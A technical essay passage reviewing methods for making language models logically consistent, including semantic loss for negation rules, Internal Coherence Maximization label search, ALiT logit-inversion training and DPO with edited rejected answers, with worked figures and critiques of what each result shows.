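Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, trained models with a loss that works for any rule of propositional logic. Their semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to combinations of truth values that obey the rule. A claim and its negation have two permitted combinations, so the loss is

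L = −log[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

At p = q = 0.5 this loss is 0.69, so answering 0.5 to everything no longer gives a loss of zero. A consistent error with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.10, the same as a correct pair of verdicts with equal confidence. In both cases, the loss falls to zero as the model becomes certain. The rule "not means false", with probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, still has a loss of zero.

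Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on simple facts, such as "an albatross is a bird", with one of three rules. The first required opposite answers for a claim and its negation, and used no labels. The second concerned implications, such as "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly", and also gave the known truth value of the first fact. The third combined the two. They measured factual accuracy with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model accepts most of the true facts and few of the false ones. Negation consistency is the share of pairs with opposite answers:

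| Training | Factual accuracy (F1) | Negation consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Implication rule and known facts | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The negation rule made the model more consistent and slightly less accurate. The paper's text describes a 19% gain in factual accuracy from this rule, but its figures show a fall of that size. Training on implications had the opposite effect, producing a model that was right about nearly every fact but gave the same answer to almost every claim and its negation.

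These figures are averages over four pairs of answer words, which behaved very differently under the negation rule:

| Answer words | F1 before | F1 after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Yes, no | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Correct, incorrect | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Right, wrong | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

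With "yes" and "no", the model gave opposite answers to every claim and its negation, but an F1 of 0.44 means that many of those answers were wrong. With the last two pairs of words, consistency fell almost to zero. Training had used only two sets of answer words, and the model had evidently learned to answer in those formats instead of learning a general rule about negation.

It may also have learned to accept every affirmative statement. On a second data set, it answered "yes" 2,538 times, never answered "no", and gave 97 answers that were neither. All the statements in that set are true, so this result can't distinguish a model that judges facts accurately from one that always says "yes".

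The high-accuracy results in the first table used known facts, which the negation rule alone doesn't supply. An earlier paper on the same method, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), acknowledges that the logical loss can reduce factual accuracy, because an implication is also satisfied when its first statement is false. The paper's remedy is to add the known facts to the rule, which isn't possible for claims that nobody can check.

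### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues published in 2025, uses contradiction rules in a different way. It first searches for a good set of labels and only then trains the model on them. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and let the pretrained model label it, with the other labelled examples in the prompt.
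3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the combinations that obey the rules and take the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if it improves the score of the whole set. Otherwise, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

The score of a set of labels D is

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

The first term, P(D), measures mutual predictability by summing the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the others. The second, I(D), counts contradictions. For mathematics solutions and TruthfulQA, the rule is that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. For Alpaca, a set of paired responses to users' requests, the rule is that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A".

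The first rule treats two different answers as contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false. This avoids the problem CCS has with two wrong answers, but it also means the rule can't prevent the search from labelling every answer false.

The rules carry little weight in the score itself. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50. Their formula, as written, counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers the score by 2 points. A rise of 0.04 in log-probability, which is about a 4% higher probability for a single label, offsets this. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they added the third step of the search to remove them.

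Without any of the rules, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. On Alpaca, the search almost always collapsed to the same label for every example, a labelling that is easy to predict but useless. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's success and that the rules mainly prevent such collapses.

A comparison with CCS supports this, because CCS relies on logical rules but has no term for predictability:

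| Data set | CCS | ICM | Training on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The reference labels for Alpaca came from individual crowd workers, and those for the other two datasets came from the benchmarks. The comparison isn't entirely fair to CCS, because CCS trains only a linear probe while ICM fine-tunes the model. However, Wen and colleagues did report CCS results for its best layer and the better of its two signs.

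Labels can predict one another for reasons other than truth. False answers in TruthfulQA have recognisable wording, as described earlier, so labelling the answers by style would also produce a fairly predictable set. To show the limits of the method, Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. Any ranking of the poems can obey the rule that two poems cannot each be better than the other, so the rule does not help find the intended ranking. The search depends on the concept the model already associates with the word "better".

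ICM's errors probably also follow the model's own concept. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with reference labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, and the model did much better with ICM's labels. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. This helps when that understanding is sound, but a misconception that the model holds across many examples would be both consistent and predictable.

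Wen and colleagues also used a variant of the method on a larger scale, to label 5,000 comparisons between responses. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another reward model assigned these scores, so they measure what that model rewards more directly than they measure truth.

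### Stronger corrections for confident answers

Yoon and colleagues designed a training method for the failure described earlier, in which a model answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. They call it Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It starts from the model's logits, the scores for each possible next token before the model converts them to probabilities. Yoon and colleagues take the change in logits that "not" already causes and amplify it:

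target = original + β·(negated − original)

With β = 1, the target is the model's response to the negated question. For each question, they use the smallest β, up to 20, at which some other token leads the original answer by at least the margin the original answer previously had over the second-ranked token.

Suppose the model gives Madrid a logit of 10 and Paris 4 in response to the original question, a lead of 6. Adding "not" changes these to 7 and 5, so Madrid still leads. Multiplying both changes by β = 3 gives Madrid 1 and Paris 7, so Paris has the required lead of 6. If Madrid's logit had started at 6, the unscaled changes would have given Madrid 3 and Paris 5. Paris would then lead by 2, the same as Madrid's original lead, so β could stay at 1.

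The model then learns to match the target distribution at the first token of its answer. A second term, with a weight of 4, penalises changes to its answers to the original questions. No one has to supply an alternative answer.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on the PopQA part of their benchmark and compared ALiT with three standard methods. One lowers the probability of the original answer, much like BERTNOT. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give an answer borrowed from another question of the same type. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer the borrowed answer to the original one. General ability is an average over four common benchmarks:

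| Training | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other benchmarks | Changed answers of the right kind, other benchmarks | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 78.04% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 77.68% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 77.95% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 76.98% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 77.36% |

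ALiT reduced the share of repeated answers from about 42% to 3% on PopQA and from 53% to 15% on the other benchmarks. It lowered general ability by 0.36 points, less than supervised fine-tuning or DPO did but more than unlikelihood training did. However, unlikelihood training often produced answers of the wrong kind, such as something other than a city when the question called for one.

After supervised fine-tuning, a model can score well by using a shortcut. On PopQA, a measure of answer variety fell from 90.9% to 8.0%, so the model gave nearly the same answer to every negated question of a given type. This works unless that answer is the one to avoid. Fine-tuning raised the share of changed answers from 53.2% to 94.8% when the original answer differed from the model's most frequent answer under negation, but lowered it from 34.2% to 18.8% when the two were the same.

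ALiT improved both groups, to 67.1% and 40.2%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table, since neither is close to 85%, so Yoon and colleagues presumably averaged them differently. The figures still suggest that a preference for certain answers remains after training.

ALiT also treats the model's original answer as the one to avoid, even when that answer is wrong. Gemma 3 12B answered only 21.9% of the PopQA test questions correctly, and Yoon and colleagues describe no step that removes wrong answers from the training data. If the model originally answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Australia?". Training would push the model away from it, possibly towards Canberra. This can't show up in the evaluation, which includes only questions the model first answered correctly.

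Training made the model far more consistent between a question and its negated version, but accuracy on the original PopQA questions was practically unchanged, at 22.1%. Training penalized changes to the answers to those original questions, so ALiT was unlikely to correct them.

### Altered answers as the rejected option

The DPO results bear on a wider idea, which is to train a model to prefer one answer to an altered version of it without asking people which is better. DPO needs a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt. Let r(y) be the log-probability of answer y under the trained model minus its log-probability under the original model. The loss is

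L = −log σ(γ[r(chosen) − r(rejected)])

Here γ is a fixed scale, which Yoon and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall even if both become less likely. For example, if the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's by 19, the difference is 14 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which may be of any kind. This would explain why DPO eliminated repeated answers on PopQA while only 42.8% of the new answers were of the right kind.

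In that experiment, both answers came from the model's own replies to real questions of the same type, so neither was likely to contain odd wording. The risk is greater when a researcher creates the rejected answer by editing the chosen one, for instance by changing a number in a worked solution. The edit may leave traces, such as a total that no longer matches the line above it, and a model can learn to reject answers with those traces without checking the mathematics.

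The training favours detecting editing marks over judging truth. Suppose that 70% of the original answers are correct and that an edit never repairs a wrong one. A perfect judge of truth can then tell the two answers apart in only 70% of pairs. In the other 30%, both answers are wrong and the judge has no preference, so its loss is 0.69 on those pairs and at least 0.21 on average over all pairs. A detector of editing marks can tell the answers apart in every pair, so its loss can approach zero. The calculation is idealised, but closing the gap would require better original answers or less visible edits, not a better judge of truth.

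High accuracy on new pairs made the same way would not show whether the model had learned to judge truth or to detect edits. A more informative test uses edits that turn a wrong answer into a right one, such as changing "Sydney" to "Canberra" in an answer about Australia's capital. A model that judges truth should prefer the edited answer, while one that detects edits should prefer the original. A researcher could also edit both answers in each pair, changing the meaning of one and only the wording of the other, so that the presence of an edit no longer identifies the rejected answer.

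### Whether consistency brings accuracy

Forecasting offers a precise way to measure how much inconsistency costs. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) compares a model's forecast for an event, F(P), with its forecast that the event will not happen, F(¬P). If the two don't sum to one, a trader could replace both with a consistent pair, p and 1 − p, and get a better total score whatever happens. With logarithmic scoring, the guaranteed gain is

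V = −2 log(√[F(P)(1 − F(¬P))] + √[(1 − F(P))F(¬P)])

If a model gives 0.9 to both a statement and its negation, the consistent forecast is 0.5 and the guaranteed gain is 1.02. The guaranteed gain is a stricter measure near certainty than the squared loss. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 have the same sum as forecasts of 0.99 and 0.11, so both pairs have a squared loss of 0.01, but the guaranteed gain is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

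Consistency improves accuracy in this limited sense, because the repaired forecasts always score better. But the repair adds no information. In the Lyon example, the model gave 0.9 to the false claim and 0.3 to its negation. The repair lowers the forecast for the claim to 0.82 and improves the total score by 0.07, but the false claim still has the higher probability. In general, the repaired forecast p exceeds 0.5 exactly when F(P) exceeds F(¬P), so this repair never changes which of the two has the higher probability.

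The same formula also covers paraphrases. If the model gives the negated question a probability of F(¬P), it implies a probability of 1 − F(¬P) for the original event, so a negation check amounts to comparing two wordings of one question. Averaging the two probabilities can cancel errors that affect only one wording, but not an error that the model makes in both.

Logical rules can improve training more when they exclude more possibilities. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports on classifiers trained with labels and a semantic loss for each task's logical rules. The comparison is indirect because these classifiers were not language models judging claims. When the rules were equivalent to the correct ones, adding this loss changed F1 by between about zero and 0.02 on average, but raised it by 0.11 to 0.15 on sudoku puzzles. Sudoku rules connect every cell to many others,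 so knowing some of the numbers excludes most wrong values for the rest. A negation rule connects a claim only to its own negation. It excludes two of the four possible combinations of verdicts, leaving the correct one and its exact reverse.
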